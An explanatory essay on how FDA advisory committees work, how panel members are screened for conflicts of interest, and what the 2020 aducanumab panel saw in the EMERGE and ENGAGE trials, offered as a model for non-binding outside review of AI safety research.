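# FDA advisory committees, the aducanumab approval, and non-binding outside review of AI safety research

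## How the FDA reviews a drug and where outside experts come in

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell in the United States. Before some of these decisions, it presents the evidence to an advisory committee, a standing panel of outside experts who discuss the case in public and usually vote. In November 2020, one of these panels considered aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, and voted almost unanimously that the evidence for it was insufficient. The FDA approved the drug seven months later, and three members of the panel resigned.

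The law lets the FDA overrule a panel, because a panel only advises. It is less clear how much expert review is worth when the agency can overrule it, and the same question now applies to AI safety research. Companies that build advanced AI systems publish evidence that their models are safe enough to use, and AI systems do a growing share of the research behind that evidence. If outside review were binding, a negative verdict would stop a company from going ahead until someone lifted it, whereas the company could reject an advisory verdict. The FDA has used advisory review for decades, mostly in public, so there is an unusually full record of how it works.

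### From the sponsor's trials to a decision

The company applying for approval, known as the sponsor, designs the trials, pays for them and reports the results. Under the federal drug-approval statute, the sponsor must first send the FDA its trial design and safety data, and may begin testing in people 30 days later. The agency can stop a trial at any time by imposing a "clinical hold". A sponsor can also ask to meet with the FDA to agree on the design and size of the trials it will rely on to show effectiveness. The FDA puts any such agreement in writing. After testing begins, the terms can change only if the sponsor consents in writing or the director of the reviewing division finds that a substantial scientific issue has come up.

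By the time an application arrives, the FDA may have spent years talking to the sponsor and may have helped shape the trials it has to judge. An outside panel usually reviews those trials without having been involved in them.

The agency takes up to 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, filing then starts a 180-day review period, which the statute allows the agency and the sponsor to extend by agreement. Physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and other FDA staff read the sponsor's analysis and run their own on the underlying data. They sometimes disagree with the sponsor or with each other.

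Congress has made those disagreements hard to hide. For every approval, FDA staff must prepare a summary review that records critical issues, disputes within the review team and how the team resolved them. Managers may not alter a scientific review once it is final. The directors of the responsible division and office either concur with the summary or write a separate review. When the agency approves a new drug, it must publish the summary within 48 hours and the wider file within 30 days, with the names of the officials who took part in the decision and consent to be named. Because these duties apply to approvals, an official who approves a drug over colleagues' objections can expect the objections to be published.

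### What counts as enough evidence

The FDA can approve a drug only if there is substantial evidence that it is effective. The statute defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug will have the effect its labelling claims. The FDA must refuse an application that lacks this evidence.

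The definition measures evidence by what experts could responsibly conclude from it. A panel of experts is an obvious place to look for the answer, but a mostly unpersuaded panel does not quite settle the question, since an official might hold that other competent people could responsibly disagree. Congress also left the finding itself to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose powers FDA officials exercise. The law itself therefore leaves room for the FDA to approve a drug after a negative vote.

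How many trials does the standard take? According to the consumer group Public Citizen, the FDA generally read a 1962 law as requiring at least two successful randomised, double-blind trials. The appeal of a second trial is partly arithmetic. If a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of looking good in one trial through luck, it has a chance of 0.025 × 0.025, or about 1 in 1,600, of looking good in two independent ones. (That assumes that the sponsor ran only two trials. Two successes out of six would be much less impressive.)

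In 1997 Congress allowed the agency to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence". Vinay Prasad, then a senior FDA official, and Martin Makary, then its commissioner, made that the normal expectation in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026). They accept many kinds of confirmation, including an understanding of the drug's mechanism, animal models, data from a related disease or from similar drugs, records of ordinary medical use, or a second trial. The agency followed with draft guidance in June 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), reads it as turning the former exception into the default. Practice has probably changed less than stated policy. BioPharma Dive, a trade publication, reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 reached the market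 on a single pivotal trial, the main trial meant to show that a drug works. Still, two trials were the stated norm when aducanumab came up for review.

There is also a faster route. Accelerated approval lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease because of its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. In Alzheimer's disease the measurement might be the amount of amyloid plaque, a protein deposit, on a brain scan. The effect has to be reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. After approval the sponsor must run a confirmatory trial to find out whether the benefit is real, and failure to conduct it counts as a violation of the drug statute. (A confirmatory trial is a different thing from the confirmatory evidence that can support a single trial. The trial tests a prediction after the drug is already on sale.)

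Accelerated approval requires substantial evidence, as ordinary approval does, but the evidence has to show different things. Ordinary approval usually depends on whether the drug helps patients. Accelerated approval depends on whether the drug changes the surrogate and whether that change is a good enough reason to expect the drug to help patients later. A panel can therefore answer a firm no on whether the drug helps patients without addressing either of the questions for accelerated approval.

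### A committee meeting, step by step

Before approving a drug whose active ingredient is new, the FDA must either refer it to a panel or summarise, in its decision letter to the sponsor, why it did not. Because the explanation comes with the decision, it is too late for anyone to use it to press for a meeting. Congress has at times been stricter. Until a 1990 law, the FDA's device centre had to take every application of one major type to a panel, according to an Institute of Medicine committee that studied the panels.

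For drugs, the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) gives high priority to possible therapeutic advances, significant safety hazards, closely balanced benefits and risks, and matters of major scientific or public controversy. A panel or any member of the public may ask for a panel to consider a drug, but the commissioner can refuse. The agency has used its discretion to hold fewer meetings in recent years.

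*FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, describes more than 30 committees. Most members are standing members with terms of up to four years. The agency can add temporary members for a single meeting, typically because they know the topic, and it sometimes adds many. Each of the two committees that review opioids has 11 core voting seats and may have one non-voting industry representative, but the FDA invited an average of about 29 members to each of the 17 most recent meetings on opioids.

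By statute, a drug panel must include people qualified to judge the safety and effectiveness of the drugs it reviews, at least two specialists in the disease, a consumer representative, and a representative of drug manufacturers with no direct stake in the matter. Full-time federal employees who administer the drug law cannot vote, so FDA staff cannot outvote the outside members. Before each meeting, FDA staff screen members for conflicts of interest and may exclude those who have one.

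Before a meeting, members receive a briefing document that summarizes the evidence. The commissioner supplies the material he or she considers relevant, and the sponsor may submit its own summary. Members can also request any material the agency has that they think necessary for "an independent judgment", including the raw data under a summary. This right is broad, but using it takes time and statistical skill, and most members have other jobs, so much depends on how the briefing document presents the evidence. The public can see the written material at the same time as the panel, except for trade secrets and other protected information.

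The FDA must announce a meeting in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at least 15 days ahead, except in an emergency. At a typical meeting on a new drug, the sponsor and FDA reviewers each present their case, and the committee members question both. An FDA employee called the designated federal officer must attend the whole meeting. *Meetings of an advisory committee*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires this officer to call or approve every meeting and to approve its agenda.

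Every advisory committee meeting includes an open public hearing, which lasts at least an hour unless the speakers finish sooner. Patients, relatives, physicians and advocacy groups can speak or send written statements. Only the committee's chair and members may question a speaker. The hearing is informal and the rules of evidence do not apply, so the panel hears a moving account of one patient and a reanalysis of a trial on the same terms.

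*Discussion and questions.* The members then discuss the case in public. The FDA can close part of a meeting, for example to protect trade secrets, but never all of it. The agency normally writes the questions on which the panel votes, and the wording matters a great deal because the same person can give different answers to "Did this trial show an effect?" and "Should the FDA approve this drug?" *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (FDA, 2008) advises agency staff to avoid leading questions, double negatives and heavy qualification, to send out the questions in advance where possible, and to clarify them before voting starts. A chair who wants to add a voting question should first check with FDA officials that it suits the meeting and does not undermine the conflict-of-interest screening.

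Panels used to vote in turn, with each member hearing the votes before their own. In the same guidance, the FDA recommended that everyone vote at once, for example by a show of hands, cards or written ballot. It warned that earlier votes may sway later ones, perhaps without the voter noticing, and that a passionate audience may make this worse. It also warned that a remark made partway through the vote can change how the remaining members understand the question, so that they end up voting on something slightly different.

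The guidance cites economists' work on herd behaviour, and a small example shows how much information voting in turn can destroy. Suppose that eleven members vote on whether a drug works, that the odds are even to begin with, and that each member's private reading of the evidence is right 70 per cent of the time. The first two vote yes. The third leans towards no, but knows that two equally reliable colleagues read the evidence the other way. Taking all three readings together, the probability that the drug works is

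(0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.7.

So the third member sensibly votes yes. The fourth member can't tell from that vote how the third read the evidence, so the fourth is in the same position, as is each member after that. The panel votes 11 to 0 for the drug even if nine members privately leaned against it. If they had all voted at once, the vote would have been 9 to 2 against.

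Real experts do not make this calculation, and some enjoy dissenting. Simultaneous voting does not entirely remove the problem, because the FDA also wants a full discussion before the vote, and a confident early speaker can lead others to follow. But a lopsided tally is better evidence when members could not copy one another's votes.

Members vote at the same time, but their votes are not secret. Someone reads each member's name and vote into the record shortly afterwards, and members may then explain their votes. The FDA reasons that the value of an expert's opinion depends on knowing whose it is. The explanations can matter as much as the tally, since two members may vote no for different reasons, and another trial might address only one of those reasons.

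A majority of the voting members present decides a question, and any voting member may file a separate report with minority views. The designated federal officer or another FDA employee prepares minutes, which the panel approves and the chair certifies. The agency records or transcribes every part of the meeting, and the transcript of the open part becomes public within 90 days, according to the FDA website that GAO cites.

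The statute gives the responsible official 90 days after the panel makes its recommendations to review them and notify "the affected persons" of a final decision or the reasons for not yet reaching one. The official must document the rationale for the final decision. The provision does not require the official to answer each of the panel's objections, or to reply to the panel at all.

### The legal status of the advice

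Much of this procedure comes from the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which covers far more than drugs. In *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, an overview for Congress, Marchsteiner explains that the act generally applies to any committee that the president or an agency sets up or uses for advice, if at least one member comes from outside the federal government. In its summary *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, counts about a thousand such committees in any given year.

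The Act has three main requirements. A committee's membership must be fairly balanced in the points of view it represents. Its meetings must be open, and the Act's text in the U.S. Code allows interested people to attend, appear before the committee or file statements, subject to reasonable rules. Its records, including transcripts, working papers and detailed minutes, must be open to inspection, except for material that the freedom of information law exempts.

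The Act gives advisory committees no power to decide. In the U.S. Code (2024), Congress declares that "the function of advisory committees should be advisory only" and leaves every matter before them to the agency or official concerned. The FDA's own rule, *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee* in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives the commissioner "sole discretion concerning action to be taken and policy to be expressed" on anything a panel considers. The rule makes no exception for unanimous votes and sets no higher burden of proof for an official who departs from one. The commissioner may approve a drug that a panel opposed or refuse one that it supported.

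If the FDA refuses an application, the law lets the sponsor challenge the refusal in a federal court of appeals, but it gives an advisory panel no similar recourse when the FDA rejects its advice. The panel's members can write articles, talk to journalists, testify if Congress invites them, or resign.

Congress and the FDA could have arranged this differently, and the agency did so for some regulatory disputes. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope* distinguishes advisory committees from a Public Board of Inquiry, which the FDA and the other parties to a dispute can agree to convene in place of a formal hearing. The regulations treat the board as a tribunal, and it prepares an initial decision with findings and reasons. The final decision may rest only on the record of the board's hearing. An advisory committee's record does not limit the agency in that way, so after the meeting officials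 can consider new analyses, or a different legal pathway, that the committee never discussed.

### Why the agency asks at all

The FDA has its own physicians and statisticians, and it reviews many drugs without convening a panel. One reason to convene one is expertise. FDA reviewers know a great deal about trials in general, but a panel can include people who treat the disease every week and have a sense of whether a patient would notice a difference of a point or two on a rating scale.

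A panel also makes the agency explain its reasoning in public. Most of a drug review is private, partly because the sponsor's data are confidential. At a meeting, the sponsor and the FDA's reviewers must present their cases to people who can question both, and outsiders often see the dispute for the first time. This can help even when the agency learns nothing new from the vote, because reviewers who know they will have to defend an analysis in public have a reason to check it again.

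The third reason is trust. FDA's *Advisory Committee Laws, Regulations and Guidance* lists public confidence among the programme's aims, alongside better decisions and more transparency. Trust is the most awkward of the three, because a panel can lend credibility to a decision only if people believe the decision could have gone the other way. An agency that convenes a panel also takes a risk, because everyone can see if it later goes against the advice.

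How visible that is depends largely on the vote, and FDA leaders have disagreed about whether to keep it. As commissioner, Robert Califf wanted to rely more on discussion and move away from "gladiator votes", his term for votes that reduce a complicated matter to a yes or a no. Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?* presents an opioid meeting without a vote as an example of the difficulty with this. At an industry conference in February 2024, other FDA officials defended voting, saying it makes a committee's deliberations clearer (Eglovitch, 2024, *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes*). The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* goes further and calls votes essential to regaining public confidence. It also recommends that the agency spell out when a panel should vote, which the 2008 guidance leaves open.

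Califf had a point about nuance, and members' explanations after a vote only partly address it. But when a committee can only advise, a vote constrains officials in a way that discussion cannot. Officials can find support for almost any decision in eight hours of expert discussion, but it is much harder to find in a vote of ten to one against, with the members' names attached.

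## How panel members are screened for conflicts of interest

A lopsided vote counts for less if the people who cast it had a financial stake in the result. Drug companies want the same specialists as the FDA and pay them to run trials, give talks and advise on products, so FDA staff check members' interests before each meeting.

### From the disclosure form to a decision

Most outside members of FDA advisory committees serve as "special government employees", temporary federal officials who work no more than 130 days a year. The criminal conflict-of-interest statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, therefore applies to them. It bars them from taking part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of certain people close to them, such as a spouse or children.

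A panel member first fills in a confidential disclosure form, Form FDA 3410. She lists any investments, jobs, consultancies, contracts and grants, her own or her family's, that are connected with the meeting's topic. She also lists relevant speaking, writing and expert-witness work from the past 12 months, and any other relationship that might make her look partial.

FDA officials told GAO that they rely on what panel members disclose and don't check other sources, which they consider unreliable or not directly relevant. Not checking is hard to defend in the case of Open Payments, a federal database of what drug and device companies pay physicians. Lurie (2024), in *Testimony of Peter Lurie, MD, MPH*, asked the agency whether it routinely consulted the database, and GAO's audit suggests that it does not. The entries may well contain mistakes, but staff could still ask members about them.

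Ethics staff read the form. If they find a problem, they work out what to do with the FDA's drug centre. The simplest answer is recusal, which either the cardiologist or the agency can choose. If the agency wants to keep her, the permission she needs depends on the problem.

A panel member with a financial conflict needs a waiver, which an official can grant on either of two grounds. Under section 208(b)(1), the official must find that her interest is "not so substantial" that it would probably affect the integrity of her service. Under section 208(b)(3), which covers only special government employees on advisory committees, the official must find that the need for her services outweighs the potential conflict. A large shareholding would probably fail the first test but could pass the second if she were hard enough to replace.

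A panel member may have no financial stake but be close to someone at the sponsor. The criminal conflict-of-interest statute does not cover this, but a reasonable person might doubt her impartiality. Under 5 C.F.R. 2635.502, the agency can give her an appearance authorization if the government's interest in her participation outweighs the concern that a reasonable person may question the integrity of the agency's work. A consultancy that has ended would normally come under this rule too, because the criminal statute concerns interests that a member still has.

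The FDA discloses waivers but not appearance authorizations. At least 15 days before the meeting, it must publish the type, nature and size of any interest it has waived, along with its reasons. Officials told GAO that federal ethics regulations generally forbid them to publish these details for authorizations. The reasons for recusals usually stay private too. Lurie, a former FDA associate commissioner who now heads a consumer group, wants the agency to disclose both authorizations and the reasons for recusals. He points out that outsiders who discover an authorized relationship often describe it as an undisclosed conflict.

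### One surgeon's shares

In January 2025 a panel considered condoliase, an injection for leg pain caused by a herniated disc in the lower back. One invited member, an orthopaedic surgeon, owned stock worth between $25,000 and $50,000 in two companies that competed with the sponsor. Ethics rules exempt such holdings only up to a total of $25,000, so the surgeon needed a waiver.

The surgeon was a regular federal employee at the Department of Veterans Affairs, so (b)(3) did not apply. Califf (2024), in *Waiver to Allow Participation in a Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee*, therefore had to find that the stake was too small to matter. According to GAO, the FDA took into account that the two holdings made up less than 5 per cent of the surgeon's investments outside real estate. (This implies that those investments totalled more than $500,000.) Califf also argued that a balanced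 panel needed both an orthopaedic surgeon and a neurosurgeon, and noted that these would be its only surgeons. The FDA posted the waiver 18 days before the meeting.

This decision looks sensible. If approval of the drug had lowered both share prices by 2 per cent, the surgeon would have lost at most $1,000. That small financial interest also favoured a vote against the sponsor.

The FDA has waived larger financial interests. In 2023 the nervous-system panel that had considered aducanumab was due to discuss another drug from the same sponsor, Biogen. One of the panel's standing members held between $100,000 and $150,000 of a competitor's stock. In *Waiver to Allow Participation in a Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee*, Marshall (2023), an FDA official, recommended a waiver under (b)(3), arguing that few people could "disentangle the difficult issues" in the application. Marshall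 added that the competitor had hundreds of products on the market or in development, so a large effect on its share price was less likely. Readers can't check this because the competitor's name is blacked out in the published memo.

Both tests leave a lot to judgement, and the FDA no longer explains publicly how it makes those judgements. Guidance from 2008 set out ten steps for deciding whether a member had a financial conflict and whether the need for the member outweighed it. The agency withdrew the guidance in 2019, intending to update it, and has not replaced it, although a 2012 law requires guidance on part of this subject. In July 2025, officials told GAO that they had a draft under review. In a March 2026 report, GAO recommended that the FDA set a timetable and, in the meantime, post whatever criteria it is using, and the health department agreed. For now, an outsider can read each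 waiver but cannot tell whether staff would treat two members with the same holdings alike.

### How often the FDA excludes members

Between June 2018 and May 2025, the two panels that review opioids met 17 times. GAO counted 496 invitations to members, 15 recusals, one waiver (the surgeon's) and seven appearance authorizations. It calls these results comparable with those of the FDA's other drug panels, for which its figures end in September 2024. The results vary a fair amount, though.

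| Panel | Meetings | Invitations | Recusals | Waivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioids (two panels) | 17 | 496 | 15 (3.0%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Cancer drugs | 26 | 673 | 57 (8.5%) | 24 (3.6%) |
| Nervous-system drugs | 6 | 92 | 7 (7.6%) | 4 (4.3%) |
| All non-opioid meetings of drug panels | 107 | 2,566 | 123 (4.8%) | 51 (2.0%) |

Recusals clearly outnumber waivers. Lurie thinks critics overlook this because only waivers cause controversy. He compares their focus on waivers to judging a sieve by "the items that slipped through". That's fair, but the counts leave out interests that members failed to declare and experts whom staff never invited because of known ties.

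The FDA used to be far more permissive about conflicts of interest. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) reviewed transcripts of 221 drug-panel meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73 per cent of them, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict. Only about 1 per cent of members' appearances ended in recusal.

At a notorious 2005 meeting on the risks of three painkillers, panel members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93 per cent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 per cent for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members' votes, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. In 2006, the Canadian medical journal CMAJ reported a "political firestorm" and a proposed budget rider that would have barred conflicted panelists.

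In 2007 Congress capped the share of places at meetings that could go to members with waivers. The cap fell by five percentage points a year, from 95 per cent in fiscal year 2008 to 75 per cent in 2012. These are presumably percentages of the earlier waiver rate, since a cap of 95 per cent of all places would have had no practical effect. Two of the studies that GAO reviewed found that waivers became less frequent and linked the decrease since late 2008 to the law.

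Congress removed the cap on waivers in 2012, but they stayed rare. In each year from 2015 to 2024, fewer than 4 per cent of meeting participants had one. The FDA evidently did not need a legal limit to keep the number down, at least once it was used to working under one.

### People whom the rules barely reach

People in the room other than the scientific members can also influence a panel, and the FDA screens them less strictly or not at all.

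The FDA doesn't screen a panel's industry representative for ties to industry, and it would make little sense to do so. FDA's *Draft Meeting Roster* (2020) for the aducanumab meeting lists a vice-president of AbbVie, a drug company other than aducanumab's sponsor, in this non-voting seat.

In April 2025 Makary, then the FDA commissioner, announced that employees of companies the agency regulates would no longer serve as official panel members where the law allowed the FDA to exclude them. He called their membership "a cozy relationship that is concerning to many Americans". The policy allowed rare exceptions where only a company employee has the necessary expertise. It can't have changed much on drug panels, because a statute requires their industry seats.

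Patient and consumer representatives do vote. Few of them take money directly from drug companies, but many help run advocacy groups that do. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), of the University of Southern California's Schaeffer Institute, studied the representatives at 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. They searched for groups in which each person had an active role, then for drug companies that had given to those groups in the same year. At 38 per cent of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group with drug-company funding. At 11 per cent, the money came from the sponsor of the drug under review. The true shares may be higher, because they assumed that a group had no drug-company donors if they could not identify any.

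On the nervous-system panel, a consumer representative with a tie of this kind attended 89 per cent of meetings, an unusually high share. That figure may overstate the problem, since only 39 consumer representatives covered 224 meetings across all the panels, and one long-serving person can account for most of a panel's total. A company's gift to a charity also probably influences a member less than a fee paid to the member. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these representatives voted differently.

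The FDA could miss a panel member's ties to an advocacy group that the sponsor funds. Under draft guidance from 2016, active participation in such a group counts as an appearance issue, so members are supposed to declare it. But the relevant section of Form 3410, "Other Involvements", takes up about 2 per cent of the form and does not mention advocacy groups. The Patient, Consumer, and Public Health Coalition (2023) complained that the consumer seat at one meeting on nonprescription drugs had gone to the lead medical writer of a firm that works for drug companies.

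The FDA also invites guest speakers, who present scientific information but do not vote. They complete a disclosure form similar to the one members complete. The agency can then withdraw the invitation, or let a speaker with a conflict present without a formal waiver if the speaker acknowledges the interest at the meeting. At the 17 opioid meetings, 15 of the 22 guest speakers disclosed financial interests. The FDA has not published how it decides which speakers' conflicts are acceptable.

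The FDA has the least control over members of the public who speak at the open hearing. It encourages them to disclose financial interests but does not require it. Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory Meetings* describes a study, published in November 2025, of 1,481 testimonies at 161 meetings between 2015 and 2023. Speakers supported approval in 82 per cent of testimonies, and 43 per cent disclosed a conflict, usually money from a drug company to them or their organisation. Support was 99 per cent among patients and relatives with personal experience of the drug. Public health advocates who did not represent a particular disease were the only group that mostly opposed approval, doing so in 72 per cent of their testimonies.

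Speakers who declared a conflict were 11 per cent more likely to support the drug, an odds ratio of about 2. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, reviewed earlier studies and found larger ratios, from 3.0 to 6.1.

Someone who did well on a drug has reason to testify for it and to accept a plane ticket from its maker, so taking the ticket doesn't show that the sponsor bought their opinion. Either way, the panel hears from a skewed sample, because patients the drug didn't help have much less reason to make the trip. It is unclear how much this affects votes, and the 2025 study was not designed to find out.

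Some critics want to ban speakers with industry funding. Yale Journal on Regulation's *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy* calls a complete ban "a stretch", legally and in practice, when the FDA is trying to hear more from patients. A ban would also limit the public's right to be heard under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Requiring speakers to disclose their funding would be much easier to justify.

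### Do financial ties predict votes?

Lurie and colleagues recounted votes from 76 FDA advisory committee meetings without the conflicted members, using one yes-or-no question about a specific drug from each meeting. Among the meetings where someone had a conflict, the margin became less favourable to the drug at 31, more favourable at eight and did not change at four. The recount did not change the majority at any meeting.

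Next they compared conflicted and unconflicted members at the same meeting, to allow for some drugs being better than others. Members with any conflict were about 10 per cent more likely to vote for the drug. The effect came from members with ties to *competitors*, who were 20 per cent more likely to vote for it, even though self-interest would be a reason to vote against it. The researchers found no significant effect for ties to the sponsor, but they had only 11 usable meetings, so they could easily have missed one.

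Lurie and colleagues suggest that people who work with any drug company may just be friendlier towards new drugs. They also suggest that the FDA had already screened out people with the worst ties to sponsors. If so, we can infer little about how the excluded people would have voted from a weak association between ties and votes among those who remain.

*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it, compared with members who had no ties. If a member without ties is equally likely to vote either way, a member tied only to the sponsor votes for it about 60 per cent of the time. For members who sat on advisory boards only for the sponsor, the odds ratio was 4.97,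 which corresponds to about 83 per cent under the same assumption.

Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no significant bias. According to The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, those who took honoraria from both were less likely to favour the sponsor than members with no ties. Someone with ties to several companies perhaps depends less on any one of them. If so, a rule that treats all ties alike excludes some people who pose little risk of bias.

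Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that members with conflicts under the FDA's narrow definition were slightly more likely to vote for approval, but that members with conflicts under a broader definition were significantly less likely to. Members' expertise predicted their votes better than their finances did. Lurie and colleagues at the FDA examined meetings from 2008 to 2014 and found no association between votes and the relationships that the agency authorizes in private, though Lurie concedes that the study had limited statistical power.

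None of these studies can show that financial ties change members' views, because a company chooses its advisers and is likely to choose people who already believe in its approach. This may not matter much for a screening rule. A member who joined the sponsor's advisory board out of enthusiasm for the drug is no more independent than one persuaded by the fees, and the public has as much reason to discount the vote. The evidence for excluding people with exclusive ties to the sponsor is therefore reasonably good, even if the direction of causation is unknown. The case for excluding everyone with any link to industry is much weaker.

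### Independence and expertise

Strict exclusion makes it harder to find expert members, because the people who know most about a new drug have often worked on it or on its rivals. McComas (2005), in *Conflicted scientists*, calls this the shared pool dilemma. In a survey of FDA advisers, many seemed more troubled by colleagues who lacked expertise than by colleagues with minor conflicts. Lurie and colleagues give an example that supports their concern. A meeting on the heart risks of a diabetes drug went ahead without a cardiologist, partly because the panel's only cardiologist had a conflict.

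Cooper and Golec offer some evidence that excluding conflicted members generally reduces a panel's expertise. They report that after the 2007 law in effect excluded these members, the average expertise of panel members dropped sharply and members became more likely to vote for approval. Congress presumably expected the reverse. Perhaps less expert members are readier to accept a confident presentation. But the study compares panels before and after the law, and the drugs they reviewed may also have changed. Lurie and colleagues are more optimistic about finding independent experts, because in seven of the 16 committees they studied, no more than 20 per cent of members' appearances involved a conflict.

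The aducanumab meeting shows how awkward screening decisions can be. David Knopman, a Mayo Clinic neurologist on the nervous-system panel, did not take part because Knopman had been a site investigator for ENGAGE, one of the two trials at issue, according to Fierce Biotech's *AdComm exodus*, which also covers Knopman's later resignation. Endpoints News' *Did anyone at Biogen ask the FDA to pull an aducanumab conscientious objector* reports that Knopman had told the FDA in writing that Biogen was relying on hopelessly biased after-the-fact analyses and could run another trial. Biogen would not comment on whether anyone there had asked the FDA to remove Knopman.

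The recusal can be explained by ordinary concerns about conflicts of interest. An investigator helps produce the data that the panel has to judge, and the sponsor normally pays the investigator's hospital for the work. Knopman had also announced his verdict before the meeting, which is a reasonable concern too. Still, people usually fear that a tie to the sponsor will make a member too lenient, and here the rule removed someone who knew one of the trials firsthand and found the evidence inadequate.

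If the FDA made an exception for investigators who turn against a drug, it would be choosing members by how it expected them to vote, which would be worse than losing a few experts. The rule has to apply to supporters and critics alike. It applied to a probable supporter in June 2023, when the agency removed a neurologist from a temporary seat on the panel for lecanemab, another Alzheimer's drug. *FDA pulls paid Eisai consultant from temporary role on adcomm*, in Endpoints News, reports that the neurologist had been a paid consultant to the drug's sponsor and had worked on its trials. Any field with few experts and a few large employers, including AI safety, will have this problem.

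Knopman's vote would hardly have mattered with such a lopsided result, but the panel could have used his knowledge of neurology. Letting conflicted experts speak but not vote is a partial solution. The FDA once proposed something similar in a draft policy that would have barred members with any financial conflict from voting, but the final version dropped it, according to Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Policy Allows Members With Financial Conflicts To Vote*. This sometimes happens without a formal policy. Lurie and colleagues found one member whom the FDA had recused for inventing a competing product, but who disclosed the conflict and gave a presentation at the same meeting's open public hearing. A good speaker can influence more votes than the one given up, so the arrangement depends on the panel knowing about the conflict.

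## What the aducanumab panel was shown, asked and voted

The panel met by video on 6 November 2020, without Knopman. Its members had to judge a drug that clearly removed a protein from patients' brains. Two large trials with the same design had tested whether the drug also helped those patients, and their results differed.

### The drug and the amyloid hypothesis

Aducanumab is an antibody that patients receive as an infusion every four weeks. It binds to clumps of amyloid beta, the protein in amyloid plaques. According to the amyloid hypothesis, the build-up of this protein drives Alzheimer's disease and causes the later damage, including tangles of another protein, tau, and the death of nerve cells. If so, a drug that clears amyloid early enough should slow the loss of memory and independence.

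In the memo explaining its decision on aducanumab, FDA (2021) cites inherited mutations that disturb amyloid and cause Alzheimer's, which suggests that amyloid is more than a by-product of the disease. The main argument against the amyloid hypothesis in 2020 was that drugs aimed at amyloid had repeatedly failed to help patients. Its defenders replied that some of those drugs had removed little plaque, and that some trials had enrolled people too late or people with no amyloid at all. Those explanations did not apply to aducanumab, because it removed a lot of plaque and its trials enrolled people at an early stage whose scans had confirmed the diagnosis.

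### EMERGE and ENGAGE

Biogen began both trials, ENGAGE (Study 301 in FDA documents) and EMERGE (Study 302), in 2015. Together they included 3,285 patients at 348 sites in 20 countries, according to Biogen. The patients were 50 to 85 years old and had mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. In each trial, a third were to receive a low dose, a third a high dose and a third a saline placebo. Each patient was to receive 20 infusions, with the main comparison at week 78.

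The target dose in the high-dose group at first depended on whether a patient carried APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. Carriers are also more prone to swelling in the brain, the drug's main side effect, so they worked up to 6 mg per kilogram of body weight, while non-carriers worked up to 10 mg. Partway through, after reassuring safety data from a smaller trial, Biogen changed the protocol so that carriers could also go up to 10 mg. ENGAGE was further along with enrolment by then, so fewer of its carriers spent a long time on the full dose.

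The primary endpoint was the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes. A rater interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well, then scores six areas, such as memory, orientation and personal care, from 0 to 3. The total runs from 0 to 18, and a higher score is worse.

When about half the patients had had time to finish, an independent committee checked whether the trials were worth continuing. It used data up to 26 December 2018 to calculate each trial's conditional power, the chance that the trial will end with a statistically significant result, given the data so far and an assumed effect in the data still to come. The committee assumed that this effect would equal the average across the two trials. That is sensible if the drug works equally well in both, but if one trial is going well and the other badly, using the average lowers the forecast for the better one. Under the plan,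 the trials were futile if conditional power was below 20 per cent for both doses in both trials. They met this criterion, and Biogen stopped them on 21 March 2019.

Patients had kept attending their visits in the meantime. When Biogen analysed all the data up to 20 March 2019, the high-dose group in EMERGE had declined by 0.39 points less than the placebo group, a 22 per cent smaller decline, with a p-value of 0.012. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the drug does nothing. In ENGAGE the high-dose group did very slightly worse than the placebo group. The House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce's *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022), a collection of internal FDA documents, gives a p-value of 0.83 for that comparison. The low-dose groups did slightly better than the placebo groups in both trials, but chance could easily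 explain the differences.

How big is 0.39 points? As a share of the whole scale, it is

0.39 ÷ 18 = 0.022, or about 2 per cent.

That comparison is a bit unfair, because patients with mild disease would not cross the whole scale in 18 months. It is fairer to compare the difference with the placebo group's decline. If 0.39 points was 22 per cent of that decline, the placebo group declined by about 0.39 ÷ 0.22 = 1.8 points and the high-dose group by about 1.4. At a steady pace, the placebo group would have taken about four months (0.22 × 18) to lose 0.39 points. So on an optimistic reading of EMERGE, the average high-dose patient declined as much in 18 months of infusions as they would have in about 14 months without the drug.

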